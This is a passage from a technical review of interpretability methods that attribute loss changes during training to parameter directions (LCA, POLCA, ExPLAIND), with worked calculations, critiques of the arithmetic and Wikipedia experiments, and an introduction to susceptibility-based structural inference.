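### Loss Change Allocation

POLCA builds on Loss Change Allocation, which Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, developed to find out which parameters are responsible for a fall in the loss. It starts from a fact of calculus: adding up slope times movement along the whole path of training gives the total change in loss,

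L(θ_T) − L(θ₀) = ∫ ∇L(θ)·dθ,

where θ₀ and θ_T are the parameters before and after training. For a single step this becomes a sum over the parameters:

change in loss ≈ Σᵢ (slope along parameter i) × (movement of parameter i).

Each term is one parameter's share of the change in loss. If two parameters have slopes of −3 and 2 and both increase by 0.1, their shares are −0.3 and +0.2, and the loss falls by about 0.1. A parameter's share is zero if its slope is zero or it doesn't move.

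The shares are in the same units as the loss and add up to its actual change, apart from approximation error. Each share's sign shows whether the parameter raised or lowered the loss. In small image classifiers, Lan and colleagues found that only 50% to 58% of the parameters that affected the loss at a typical step lowered it.

The approximation assumes the slope stays constant during a step. To reduce the error, the team computed the gradient at the start, middle and end of each step and averaged the three with weights of 1, 4 and 1. If the error was still above 0.001, they divided the step further.

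### From parameters to directions

Unlike Loss Change Allocation, POLCA uses arbitrary directions instead of single parameters, treats each example separately instead of averaging over the dataset, and adds a term for curvature. An example is one token to be predicted, together with the text before it.

Let gₜ(x) be the gradient of the loss on example x at checkpoint t, let dₜ be the movement of the parameters between checkpoints t and t + 1, and let b be a direction of length one. Without the curvature term, the share of x's loss change that belongs to b is

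(b·gₜ(x)) × (b·dₜ),

which is the slope of x's loss along b times the distance the model moved along b. An implementer doesn't need to store a full gradient for every token. The slope b·gₜ(x) is just the rate at which x's loss changes as the model moves along b, and forward-mode differentiation can compute that rate for a whole batch of tokens at once.

If there were as many perpendicular directions as parameters, the shares would add up to the whole first-order change in loss. In the arithmetic experiments, Kangaslahti and colleagues used 50 directions for a model with 9.5 million parameters. The shares therefore leave out all movement outside those 50 directions and are not guaranteed to add up to the actual change in loss.

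### Choosing the directions

The team take their directions from the Hessian of the average loss, choosing those along which the loss curves most. They expect these to be interpretable because a direction of high curvature may represent a boundary between two decisions. The procedure goes through the saved checkpoints in order:

1. Start with an empty set of directions, B.
2. At the next checkpoint, compute the Hessian H of the average loss on a sample of training examples.
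3. Remove the part of H that lies along directions already in B.
4. Find the top k eigenvectors of what is left and add them to B.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the last checkpoint.

With the directions as the columns of a matrix B, step 3 multiplies H by

Π = I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ.

This makes every new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. Since the directions also have length one, Π simplifies to I − BBᵀ. The Lanczos method is usually used to find top eigenvectors without writing out the Hessian, but it requires a symmetric matrix. ΠH is generally not symmetric, so we can use ΠHΠ instead, which is symmetric and has the same eigenvectors for nonzero eigenvalues.

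For arithmetic, the team used 1,250 training examples to estimate the Hessian and added one direction every 200 steps of a 10,000-step run. For English, they used 1,000 examples and added one direction every 750 steps of a 14,000-step run. That schedule allows only 18 or 19 directions, but their settings list 30, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to find out which figure is right.

POLCA uses each direction for the whole run, including the steps before the checkpoint where it found that direction. It can therefore only analyse a finished run. A breakthrough along a direction may occur far from that checkpoint.

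### The curvature term

Slope times movement can badly misestimate the change in loss along a highly curved direction. One example is gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.02 on the toy loss from the first section, ½(100a² + b²). If a starts at 0.1, the slope along a is 10, so the first step moves a by −0.2, to −0.1. The next step moves it back to 0.1. The part of the loss that depends on a is 0.5 at both points, but slope times movement gives a fall of 2 at every step. Adding half the curvature times the squared movement, ½ × 100 × 0.2² = 2, gives the correct change of zero.

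POLCA adds the same kind of term for each example:

share of b = (b·gₜ(x)) (b·dₜ) + ½ λₜ(x, b) (b·dₜ)²,

where λₜ(x, b) is the curvature of x's own loss along b. Computing this for every token, direction and checkpoint would be expensive, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the curvature of the average loss, λₜ(X, b):

λₜ(x, b) ≈ λₜ(X, b) × (b·[gₜ₊₁(x) − gₜ(x)]) / (b·[gₜ₊₁(X) − gₜ(X)]).

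The reasoning is that if the slope of x's loss changed three times as much as the average slope did over the same movement, x's loss should be three times as curved. This formula uses gradients, as the derivation in the paper's appendix does. The formula in the paper's main text has losses in their place, but a loss is a single number and can't be projected onto a direction, so an implementation should use gradients.

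The estimate is unstable when the average slope hardly changes, because it then divides by a number close to zero. There is a way round this. If b is an eigenvector of the average Hessian at checkpoint t, the average slope changes by about λₜ(X, b) × (b·dₜ), and the whole formula reduces to

share of b ≈ (b·dₜ) × ½(b·gₜ(x) + b·gₜ₊₁(x)).

This is the movement times the average of the slopes before and after it, a simpler relative of the correction that Lan's team used.

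The derivation also assumes that b is an eigenvector of each example's own Hessian. If it isn't, moving along one direction can change the slope along another. Suppose an example's Hessian for two directions is a 2×2 matrix of ones, and the model moves a distance of 1 along each direction. Curvature then adds ½ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 to the loss, but the separate terms for the two directions add only ½ each. The remaining 1 comes from the interaction between the directions, so it doesn't belong to either one alone.

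Kangaslahti and colleagues write that this assumption is "unlikely to be correct". They checked the estimate against the true value on 400 tokens, five directions and the first ten checkpoints, and found a typical error of 0.145. They consider this close, but they don't give the typical size of the true value, so it is hard to judge whether the error is small.

In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained an image classifier and found small groups of images that pulled the parameters in opposite directions. For instance, making the model more likely to classify images with blue sky as planes lowers the loss on planes and raises it on everything else photographed against the sky. The losses of such images were far more curved along the top eigenvector of the average Hessian than those of random images. A few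 unusual examples may therefore account for much of the average curvature, and the top eigenvector may provide little information about a typical example.

The curvature term seems to matter little in practice. Kangaslahti and colleagues compared POLCA curves computed with and without it in the arithmetic model and described them as very similar. Their table lists a cosine similarity of 0.0005 and a distance of 0.99987, which would make the curves almost unrelated, so the two column headings are probably swapped. If the similarity is 0.99987, an implementer could probably leave the term out when checkpoints are this close together.

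### A calculation with two examples

The running total of an example's shares along one direction is its projected loss:

L_b(x, t) = sum of the shares of b at all checkpoints before t.

It starts at zero and falls whenever movement along b lowers the example's loss. Suppose answer digit A needs a carry, answer digit B doesn't, and training moves the model along two directions, b₁ and b₂. To keep the arithmetic short, the slopes below are constant within each interval, so there is no curvature term.

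| Interval | Movement along b₁ and b₂ | Slopes for A | Shares for A | Slopes for B | Shares for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0 and −1 | 0 and −0.3 | 0 and −1 | 0 and −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 and 0.1 | −1 and 0 | −0.3 and 0 | 0 and −3 | 0 and −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0 and −1 | 0 and −0.3 | 0 and −1 | 0 and −0.3 |

The loss on each example falls by 0.3 in every interval. If both start at 1.0, their exact loss curves are identical straight lines, but their projected losses are different:

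| After interval | Exact loss of A and B | A along b₁ | B along b₁ | A along b₂ | B along b₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

A's loss along b₁ has a single sudden drop, in the second interval, while B's doesn't change. Clustering the projected losses along b₁ would easily separate the two examples, which no clustering of the exact losses could do.

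### Clustering the curves

Before clustering, the team apply two filters. They discard any direction along which the average projected loss rises between the first and last checkpoints, since movement along it did not help the model overall. For each remaining direction, they remove the tokens whose projected loss rises. The second filter means that POLCA can't find groups of examples whose predictions got worse because of a new skill, as the "Potter" prediction did when Olsson's models learned induction.

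They cluster the remaining curves separately for each direction, so one token can belong to a different group along each. The algorithm is HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. It gradually lowers the distance at which two curves count as neighbours, keeps the groups that survive over a wide range of distances, and marks the other curves as outliers. The researcher has to set two numbers, the smallest allowed cluster and the number of neighbours:

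| Setting | Arithmetic | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens analysed | 5,000 | 12,600 |
| Smallest allowed cluster | 150 | 300 |
| Neighbours used to judge density | Tokens ÷ 15 | Tokens ÷ 15 |

A skill that appears in fewer than 150 (3%) of the arithmetic tokens can't form its own cluster. The density setting may be stricter. If it is based on all 5,000 tokens, HDBSCAN measures the density around each curve by the distance to roughly its 333rd nearest neighbour. For a group of 200 tokens, that neighbour lies outside the group, so even a very tight group may not stand out.

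The team chose the settings that performed best on arithmetic, then used similar values for English. They also tried several other ways of choosing directions, including using only the Hessian at the end of training, and kept the one that worked best on arithmetic. Performance on arithmetic presumably meant recovering digit positions and carries, which the team had already labelled. POLCA doesn't use labels, but human categories influenced both its directions and its cluster settings.

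The paper is also inconsistent about how often to compute the shares in the arithmetic run. The text gives an interval of 20 steps, and the table of settings gives 5. Over 10,000 steps, that means either 500 or 2,000 rounds of computation, each covering 5,000 tokens and 50 directions. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the slopes could change so much between them that the shares would be unreliable.

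### Dating a breakthrough

Kangaslahti and colleagues locate breakthroughs in exact or projected loss curves using a rule that Chen's team had used for BERT. It picks the step where the change over the next Δ steps most exceeds the change over the previous Δ. They describe this step as the start of the breakthrough. That was correct for Chen's team, whose grammar scores rose, because a rising curve bends upwards where the rise begins. But loss falls during a breakthrough, and a falling curve bends upwards where it levels off, so the rule as printed finds the end of the drop.

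The 41st skill in the first section's calculation, whose loss fell from 0.95 to 0.05 between steps 3,900 and 4,200, shows this. With Δ = 100:

| Step | Change over the next 100 steps | Change over the previous 100 steps | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | −0.46 | −0.22 | −0.24 |
| 4,100 | −0.22 | −0.46 | +0.24 |

A search over every step puts the maximum at about step 4,133, after 84% of the drop, and the minimum at about step 3,967, after 16%. To find the start of a drop, an implementer should therefore take the minimum, or reverse the sign of the curve before applying the rule. The code behind the experiments may already do this.

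The sign affects which breakthroughs count as hidden. The team choose a step τ after which the average exact loss is flat, and call a cluster's breakthrough hidden if its members' average breakthrough date is later than τ. In the arithmetic experiments, τ is 1,000 and Δ is 100. A drop of the same shape centred on step 950 would start at about 867 and level off at about 1,033. The printed rule would count it as hidden, although most of the drop would come before the average loss became flat.

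The test also doesn't require a drop of any particular size or speed, so a cluster of noisy curves with random dates would pass easily in a 10,000-step run. In the team's experiments, though, few clusters along random directions passed. Averaging the dates can mislead too. If half of a cluster's curves break at step 200 and the other half at step 2,400, the average is step 1,300, when none of them broke. A stricter test would require a minimum drop and report how many curves pass individually.

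### Does learning happen along the most curved directions?

The choice of directions relies on a finding by Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018). *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* showed that, soon after training begins, most of the gradient lies along the few directions in which the loss has the highest curvature, and suggested that learning may happen along these directions.

Later experiments contradict that suggestion. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?*, restricted each update to those directions, and the loss stopped falling. They saw similar behaviour with momentum and with adaptive optimisers, the type used to train the POLCA models. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that when training continues without the most curved directions, the loss falls just as in ordinary training.

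The toy loss shows how both findings can be true. With a at 0.1 and b at 1, the gradient is 10 along a and 1 along b, so 99% of its squared length lies along a. Yet a only jumps back and forth between 0.1 and −0.1, while b shrinks by 2% at every step, so all the lasting decrease in the loss comes from b, the flatter direction.

Kangaslahti and colleagues cite an earlier version of Song's paper and expect the very top eigenvectors to reflect such oscillation. They rely on two safeguards. They add new perpendicular directions throughout training, which should bring in some with steadier movement, and their first filter removes directions along which the average loss rises. But a direction that mostly oscillates can still pass the filter if its projected loss ends slightly below zero. The algorithm also always chooses the most curved direction left, so it may never reach the flat ones where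 much of the learning happens.

Fifty directions are probably too few to contain everything a model learns. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) also restricted training to chosen directions, selected by how changes to the starting parameters affect the trained ones. Training worked well with about 300 directions of one kind or about 1,000 of another. These directions differ from POLCA's, so the comparison is rough. POLCA can still be useful if some skills show up along its directions, but failing to find a skill there is not evidence that the model lacks it.

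### Does a direction correspond to a skill?

POLCA also assumes that a skill follows the same straight direction throughout training, though the team concede that a real breakthrough may not. To support the assumption, they cite research on models late in training, which found no bump in the loss along a straight line between two checkpoints with similar capabilities. This suggests that straight lines in parameter space can be meaningful, but it doesn't show that Hessian eigenvectors are the right directions to use.

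The choice matters because a breakthrough can appear or disappear when the directions change. In the calculation with A and B, replace b₁ and b₂ with two perpendicular directions halfway between them, c₁ = (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and c₂ = (b₁ − b₂)/√2. The movements and gradients are the same as before, but the shares become:

| Interval | A along c₁ | A along c₂ | B along c₁ | B along c₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
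| 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

A now improves steadily along both directions, and B has a sudden change. Both descriptions add up to exactly the same losses. We can therefore learn about a model from a projected breakthrough only if we have an independent reason to prefer the directions that reveal it. Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the best choice of directions an open question.

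Several skills may also share a direction. The team accept that one eigenvector could represent many concepts, and suggest that non-perpendicular directions might separate them better. If two skills use the same direction at different times, clustering can still tell them apart. If they use it at the same time and to the same extent, their examples end up in one group, which is the problem POLCA was meant to solve.

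Shared timing along a direction is also weaker evidence of a shared skill than it seems. The movement b·dₜ is the same for every example, and only the slopes differ. If the model suddenly moves a long way along b at step 3,000, the projected loss changes at that step for every example with a nonzero slope along b, whatever skill the example needs. The groups then depend mainly on the size and sign of the slopes.

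The sign can reveal opposing groups of examples, whose projected losses move in opposite ways along a direction that favours one group. Rosenfeld and Risteski found such groups in text as well as images, for example passages where "the" follows a colon and passages where a new line follows one. They picked out the groups by eye from the examples whose loss changed most in a single step, and suggested automating this by clustering on loss history or gradient. POLCA can separate two opposing groups, but only if both still improve overall along the direction, because its filter removes examples that don't before clustering begins.

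## What POLCA found in arithmetic and English

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on addition and on English text. The addition results are much easier to judge because we can compute which skills an answer needs, while English text has no such answer key.

### Adding three-digit numbers

The team trained a three-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers, using 640,000 sums over 10,000 steps. They then analysed 1,250 validation sums. The model writes each answer as four digits, so these sums gave 5,000 tokens.

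The team used two labels for each token to score the clusters: its place (ones, tens, hundreds or thousands) and whether it receives a carry from the place to its right. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the tens digit receives a carry because 7 + 6 = 13. The hundreds digit doesn't, because 0 + 2 + 1 is only 3, but the thousands digit does.

Clustering the exact loss curves produced two clusters, which largely reflected the digit's place. The model learns the four places at different times, so their loss curves look very different. Within a place, the curves with and without a carry are much more alike, and carries made up at most 51% of either cluster.

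POLCA did better. One cluster along the first of its 50 directions contained mostly thousands digits. In one cluster along the second direction, 90% of the tokens had a carry. The third direction picked out carries into the thousands place. Some tokens' projected losses changed abruptly while their exact losses fell more smoothly.

The size of a projected loss is hard to interpret. Along the second direction, the plotted values reach about −4, although the exact loss on these tokens is always below 4. The decrease attributed to one direction can exceed the total decrease if movement along other directions raises the loss, or if POLCA overestimates the decrease along a direction in which the parameters oscillate. Projected losses are therefore better for comparing tokens than for measuring how much a skill contributes.

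### What a random cluster would score

A homogeneity of 0.90 means little unless we know how common carries are. Kangaslahti's team don't give a chance rate, but we can calculate one by assuming that every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 produce a carry into the tens place. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of two-digit endings, 4,950 produce a carry into the hundreds place.

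| Answer digits | Share that receive a carry |
| --- | --- |
| Ones | 0 |
| Tens | 0.45 |
| Hundreds | 0.495 |
| Thousands | 0.4995 |
| All four places | 0.36 |
| Tens and hundreds only | 0.47 |

The last row is the best baseline because the team scored only clusters in which more than 85% of the carries were in the tens or hundreds place. The thousands digit is 1 with a carry and 0 without one, so a method that only grouped tokens by their answer digit would appear to detect carrying there. In the tens and hundreds places, every answer digit is equally likely with or without a carry, so grouping by answer would score no better than chance. This rules out the simplest uninteresting explanation for POLCA's result.

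POLCA also produces many more clusters than the exact loss does, so its best cluster is more likely to score well by chance. If each of the 50 directions gave three clusters, and each cluster were a random draw of 150 tokens (the smallest size allowed) with a carry rate of 0.47, the best of the 150 clusters would typically have a homogeneity of about 0.58. Chance could easily explain the 0.51 from the exact loss, but not a score above 0.9.

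The right baseline may still be higher than 0.47. Before clustering each direction, POLCA discards the tokens whose projected loss rises, which removed an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 tokens. If movement along a direction helps with carries and hurts other predictions, this filter alone would leave mostly carries. The separation credited to clustering would then depend only on whether each token's loss rose or fell, not on when it changed. Reporting the share of carries among the tokens that pass the filter would test this.

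### Comparison with simpler signals

The team also clustered several other signals the same way. One was Loss Change Allocation (LCA), applied to the 50 parameters with the largest values at the end of training. Another was the squared slope of each token's loss along POLCA's directions, which ignores the sign of the slope and how far the model moved.

The table gives results for the cluster with the highest homogeneity, except in the last column, which covers all the clusters. Recall is the share of carries that the cluster contains, and F1 is 2hr/(h + r), where h is homogeneity and r is recall.

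| Signal | Homogeneity | Recall | F1 | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0.617 | 0 |
| Change in exact loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0.678 | 0 |
| Squared slope | 0.664 | 0.947 | 0.781 | 0.284 |
| LCA | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.019 |
| POLCA without curvature | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.848 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.838 | 0.355 |

A single group containing every digit outside the ones place would have a homogeneity of 0.48, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.65. The exact-loss cluster scores lower than that, so it provides no information about carrying. POLCA's clusters clearly do, though POLCA's lead over LCA is smaller on F1 than on homogeneity. The recall figures exclude tokens that the clustering algorithm marked as outliers, so POLCA's best cluster may contain well under 74% of all the carries in the test sums.

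The squared slope uses the same directions as POLCA but gives much less homogeneous clusters, so the sign of the slope, the model's movement, or both must help to isolate carries. The curvature term contributes little, since removing it slightly lowers homogeneity and slightly raises F1. This also supports the suspicion that two columns are swapped in the team's table comparing versions with and without curvature.

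These scores are probably optimistic, because the team chose the clustering settings and the type of direction by how well they performed on this same task. If they tuned the settings for POLCA and then reused them for the exact loss, the comparison also favours POLCA. A smaller minimum cluster size, for example, might have split the two exact-loss clusters further. The team give no results from repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary.

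### Random directions also find carries

To test whether the choice of directions matters, the team replaced them with random perpendicular directions. They also went through the checkpoints in random order when choosing directions from the Hessian.

| Directions | Homogeneity of best cluster | Recall of best cluster | Average recall of top three | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
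| Random | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.59 | 0.031 |
| Hessian, shuffled checkpoints | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.72 | 0.304 |
| Hessian, in order | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.76 | 0.355 |

Random directions contain no information about curvature, yet one of them gave a cluster that was 90% carries. This is probably because tokens with similar gradients have similar slopes along any direction, so their projected losses are also similar. If carries have similar gradients, some random directions will separate them from other tokens.

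In that case, most of the information about carrying comes from the gradients of individual tokens, which Michaud and colleagues also clustered. Directions from the Hessian help gather more of the carries into one cluster. It is less certain that they make the clusters more homogeneous, because the shuffled version scored lower than random directions.

The hidden breakthroughs, by contrast, depend heavily on the Hessian, appearing in about a third of the clusters along Hessian directions and almost none along random ones. Kangaslahti and colleagues attribute them mostly to the choice of directions, because the squared slope along the same directions also reveals many of them.

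POLCA can group examples that need a carry, and it can find sudden changes late in training. But a homogeneous carry cluster is not evidence that the model learned carrying suddenly, because random directions also isolate carries even though they reveal almost no hidden breakthroughs. The team reports the two results separately and doesn't say how many clusters with hidden breakthroughs match a known skill.

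Some of the late changes may also result from how POLCA chooses its directions. About nine in ten directions come from checkpoints after step 1,000, and gradients at a checkpoint tend to be large along the sharply curved directions that POLCA picks there. A direction chosen late could therefore show late changes even if the model learned no new skill. The shuffled version uses the same checkpoints and also finds many hidden breakthroughs, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

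The team note that breakthroughs along a direction aren't directly tied to the checkpoint where POLCA found it. The second direction, which isolated carries, comes from the first few hundred steps. Comparing the time of the breakthrough with the time of that checkpoint across all the clusters would show how strongly the two are linked.

A more direct test would be to undo the model's movement along the carry direction and see whether it mainly gets worse at sums with carries. Naidu and colleagues did something similar when they removed the carry from a model's activations. Kangaslahti's team hope POLCA can show where in the weights a breakthrough happens, but they did not try this kind of intervention.

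### Grammar and punctuation in Wikipedia

For English, the team trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia and analysed 12,600 tokens. Training lasted 14,000 steps and covered about 115 million tokens, roughly as much text as a Pythia model processes in its first 55 steps. The model was small and early in its learning, so the experiment can't show whether POLCA would find more advanced skills.

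They started with 30 directions. POLCA's filters removed four of them and, along each of the rest, an average of 6,656 tokens. (The published examples include directions 28 and 29, so 30 is probably the correct number, and the stated interval of 750 steps between directions is probably too long.)

To describe the clusters, an automatic tagger assigned a part of speech to each token and the three before it. For each of these four positions, the team found the smallest set of parts of speech that covered 70% of the cluster. They called a label simple if it needed at most two. Of the 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The team then refined the labels by hand. The paper shows clusters from six directions:

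| Direction | Clusters |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | Punctuation after a noun phrase; nouns in noun phrases; "of" |
| 13 | "from" and "the" after a sentence's first clause; repeated line breaks; commas after a parenthetical phrase |
| 16 | Foreign-language names; repeated line breaks; tokens after a proper noun |
| 23 | Appositive noun phrases; other phrases after a comma; repeated line breaks |
| 28 | Verbs and nouns in a phrase that opens a sentence; padding |
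| 29 | Tokens after a comma; padding |

Five of the 16 clusters are either padding (filler tokens that bring short texts up to a standard length) or repeated line breaks, which require little knowledge of language. Most of the others concern grammar or punctuation.

The most interesting pair of clusters comes from direction 23. The first contains appositives, which are phrases that rename the noun beside them, as "a type of diacritic" does in "a diaeresis, a type of diacritic". The second contains phrases that look similar but have another role, such as items in a list. When the projected loss of one cluster fell, the other's rose, so the same change in the parameters helped one kind of prediction and hurt the other. The decreases were generally larger than the increases.

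The mirrored curves could mean that the model was learning to distinguish the two constructions, but parameters bouncing back and forth along a sharply curved direction would also produce them. The changes are small, around 0.1, compared with an exact loss that starts near 10.

### What the English labels show

The team does not report how often simple labels would fit random groups of tokens, but random grouping is unlikely to explain the labels. If the two most common parts of speech made up 40% of the text, for example, they would almost never make up 70% of a random group of 300 tokens.

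Clusters based on a single word are a more serious concern. A cluster containing only "of" automatically gets a simple label, because "of" is a preposition. As with Michaud's gradient clusters, examples that need different skills may cluster together just because they share a next token. A useful comparison would be to group tokens by the next or previous word and count how many groups get simple labels.

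The criterion is also easy to meet. A direction passes if any of its clusters has a simple label at any of the four positions, so a direction with three clusters has 12 chances to pass. The figure of 22 out of 26 shows that the clusters often follow regular patterns in the text, but not that each corresponds to something the model learned as a unit.

The criterion can miss real skills, such as copying an earlier word, which may involve any part of speech. Kangaslahti and colleagues think the directions without simple labels probably contain other interpretable clusters.

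The hand-refined names are less reliable than the automatic labels. The paper's table lists one cluster from direction 13 as "from" and "the" after the first clause, but the main text describes it as "to" and "from". One of the three examples shown ends with "After the war the", but "After the war" is a phrase, not a clause. Similarly, one example in the appositive cluster is the part of a document title after a colon.

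The team checked that the examples nearest the centre of each cluster fit its name, but they didn't measure how many of the other members fit it. They could test this by giving people a cluster's name and asking them to pick out its members from a mixed set of tokens.

### Late drops in the exact loss

Clustering the exact loss curves of the English tokens produced only two clusters, one of padding and one of tokens that continue a multi-token noun. The breakthroughs in both clusters came very early in training, and Kangaslahti's team concluded that the exact loss obscures later ones.

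Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest a different explanation. They found drops in the exact loss on individual tokens throughout much longer training runs, so late drops can be visible without dividing the loss by direction. For the sample tokens they plotted from three independent runs, the loss on a given token fell at a similar time in each run.

Clustering may hide these drops because tokens' learning times are spread continuously, with many early and progressively fewer later. With a minimum cluster size of 300 tokens, HDBSCAN could easily cluster the tokens learned early and treat those learned late as outliers. Sorting tokens by the time of their main drop would be a stronger baseline for POLCA.

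Such a baseline still couldn't separate two skills that the model learns at the same time. The carry results show that POLCA can distinguish examples with similar exact loss curves, which is better evidence for the method than the lack of late breakthroughs in the exact-loss clusters.

### Larger models and later work

Kangaslahti and colleagues name two main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models: the computation needed to find directions from the Hessian and the need for closely spaced checkpoints. Based on the experiments with random and shuffled directions, they suggest that directions requiring less computation would probably work nearly as well. But the shuffled version needs just as many Hessian calculations, and the random directions, which do require less computation, missed nearly all the hidden breakthroughs. Random directions might be enough for researchers who only want to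 group examples, but those looking for breakthroughs would need another source of directions.

No independent team appears to have repeated the arithmetic or English experiments by December 2026. The closest later work divides the loss in other ways. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, criticise both LCA and POLCA for being approximate and for not linking a change in loss to the training examples that caused it. Their method traces each update to its sources:

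change in loss on x = −Φ(x)·(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_decay).

Here Φ(x) is the gradient of x's loss, averaged along the straight line between the old and new parameters. Each numbered u is the part of the update due to one training example, including its lasting effect through momentum, and the last term is the part due to weight decay. The equation is exact, but finding the average gradient requires computing the gradient at many points along the line.

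With 100 points per update, the method reproduced every prediction of two small image classifiers and a transformer trained on modular addition, but with 10 points it reproduced only 75% of the transformer's predictions. POLCA uses far fewer gradient measurements, so its errors could also build up over a long run. This may matter less for clustering, which only requires that similar examples have similar errors.

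*ExPLAIND* divides the change among parameters or layers and doesn't search for unknown groups of examples. It found two phases in the training of EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Learning in the non-attention blocks of the outer layers dominated the first phase, and attention in the middle layers had relatively more influence in the second.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's checkpoints are too far apart to follow every update, so the team simulated a single update at each one. They added the sequences under study to a batch of training text and measured how the update would change the loss on each sequence. Pythia's optimiser settings at each checkpoint aren't public, so they left out momentum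 and estimated how the optimiser would scale each parameter's update.

The 128 sequences studied were split into four equal groups by whether they were memorised and whether the training data contained more than five copies of them. A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Each sequence was scored on how closely the direction of its update to Pythia-1B matched the direction that would reduce the loss on that sequence. A score of 1 means the directions match, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Memorised sequences scored 0.3 to 0.4 if they had more than five copies and about 0.25 if they had five or fewer. Sequences that were not memorised scored about 0.18.

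From about step 256, updates from other text tended to undo the model's learning of the memorised sequences with many copies. These updates had little effect on the sequences with few copies, which may explain why the model could memorise them without much repetition.

This shows that researchers can divide the loss on individual examples in much larger models without closely spaced checkpoints. But Eichin and colleagues chose the four groups in advance, so the study is top-down. A simulated update shows how the model would respond at a checkpoint, not what happened between that checkpoint and the next, so it can't date a breakthrough the way POLCA tries to.

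## Grouping text by how a model's components respond

Researchers can group examples by susceptibilities as well as by losses and gradients. A susceptibility estimates how an attention head would respond if a token in a particular context had slightly more weight in the training data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Timaeus introduced susceptibilities in *Structural Inference*, and Timaeus staff later applied the method to training histories and to Pythia.

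### Measuring a response without retraining

Retraining a model for every token would cost far too much. The team instead sample nearby parameter settings w at random, as in LLC estimation. If one token gets a small extra weight h, the loss that guides the sampling becomes

L(w) + h[ℓ(w) − L(w)],

where L is the average loss and ℓ is the loss on that token. This multiplies the probability of drawing each setting by a factor proportional to exp(−nβh[ℓ(w) − L(w)]). The average of any measured quantity φ therefore changes at a rate of −nβ times its covariance with ℓ − L. Dividing by nβ gives the susceptibility:

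χ = −Cov[φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)].

For an attention head, φ is the rise in average loss when only that head's weights change. The formula uses only samples from around the original model, so one set of samples per head works for every token.

Suppose four draws for one head raise the average loss by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and affect three tokens differently:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Susceptibility |
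| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in loss on token A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.0125 |
| Change in loss on token B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.0125 |
| Change in loss on token C | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.025 |

Damaging the head makes token A much harder to predict, so its susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues call this "expression", meaning that the head helps the model predict the token. Damaging the head makes token C easier to predict, so its susceptibility is positive, which they call "suppression".

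Token B also has a positive value, although the head has no effect on that token. The formula compares each token with the average token, so a positive value may mean only that the head matters less for this token than for most. Subtracting each head's mean over all tokens, as the team do before their analysis, doesn't remove this ambiguity. A positive value alone therefore doesn't justify the word "suppression".

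### Induction heads in the response matrix

The team studied a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each, the same model whose training Hoogland's team had divided into stages. They took 20,000 tokens from each of their text sources and arranged the susceptibilities in a response matrix, with a row for each token and a column for each head. They applied principal component analysis to each layer's columns to find response patterns that several heads share. They call this approach structural inference.

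The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All the heads respond positively along it to word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, and negatively to spaces and the beginnings of words. Baker and colleagues suggest that this component reflects how the model divides text into words.

The way they compute the covariance may also contribute. A covariance is the mean of a product minus the product of the means. Their code computes the mean of ℓ − L from draws in which every weight in the model moves, instead of just the head's. That mean is the same for all heads, so it adds a shared pattern to each token's row.

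The second component explained much less of the variation (1.8% and 0.4%), but it separated the heads by function. In the second layer, the two induction heads were on one side and the six multigram heads on the other. In the first layer, it picked out the three heads that supply the induction heads with information about the previous and current tokens. Among the tokens, it contrasted repeated sequences with word endings. The induction heads and the heads that supply them stood out in the same way in all four training runs.

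The analysis used no information about what any head did. The researchers could recognise the result because they had defined six token patterns by hand and earlier studies had worked out the heads' functions. For example, a token counted as part of an induction pattern if it completed a pair of tokens from earlier in the text and normally followed the first token of that pair less than 5% of the time. The third component was harder to interpret. Three of its five positive heads were known to match brackets, but the role of at least one other was unclear.

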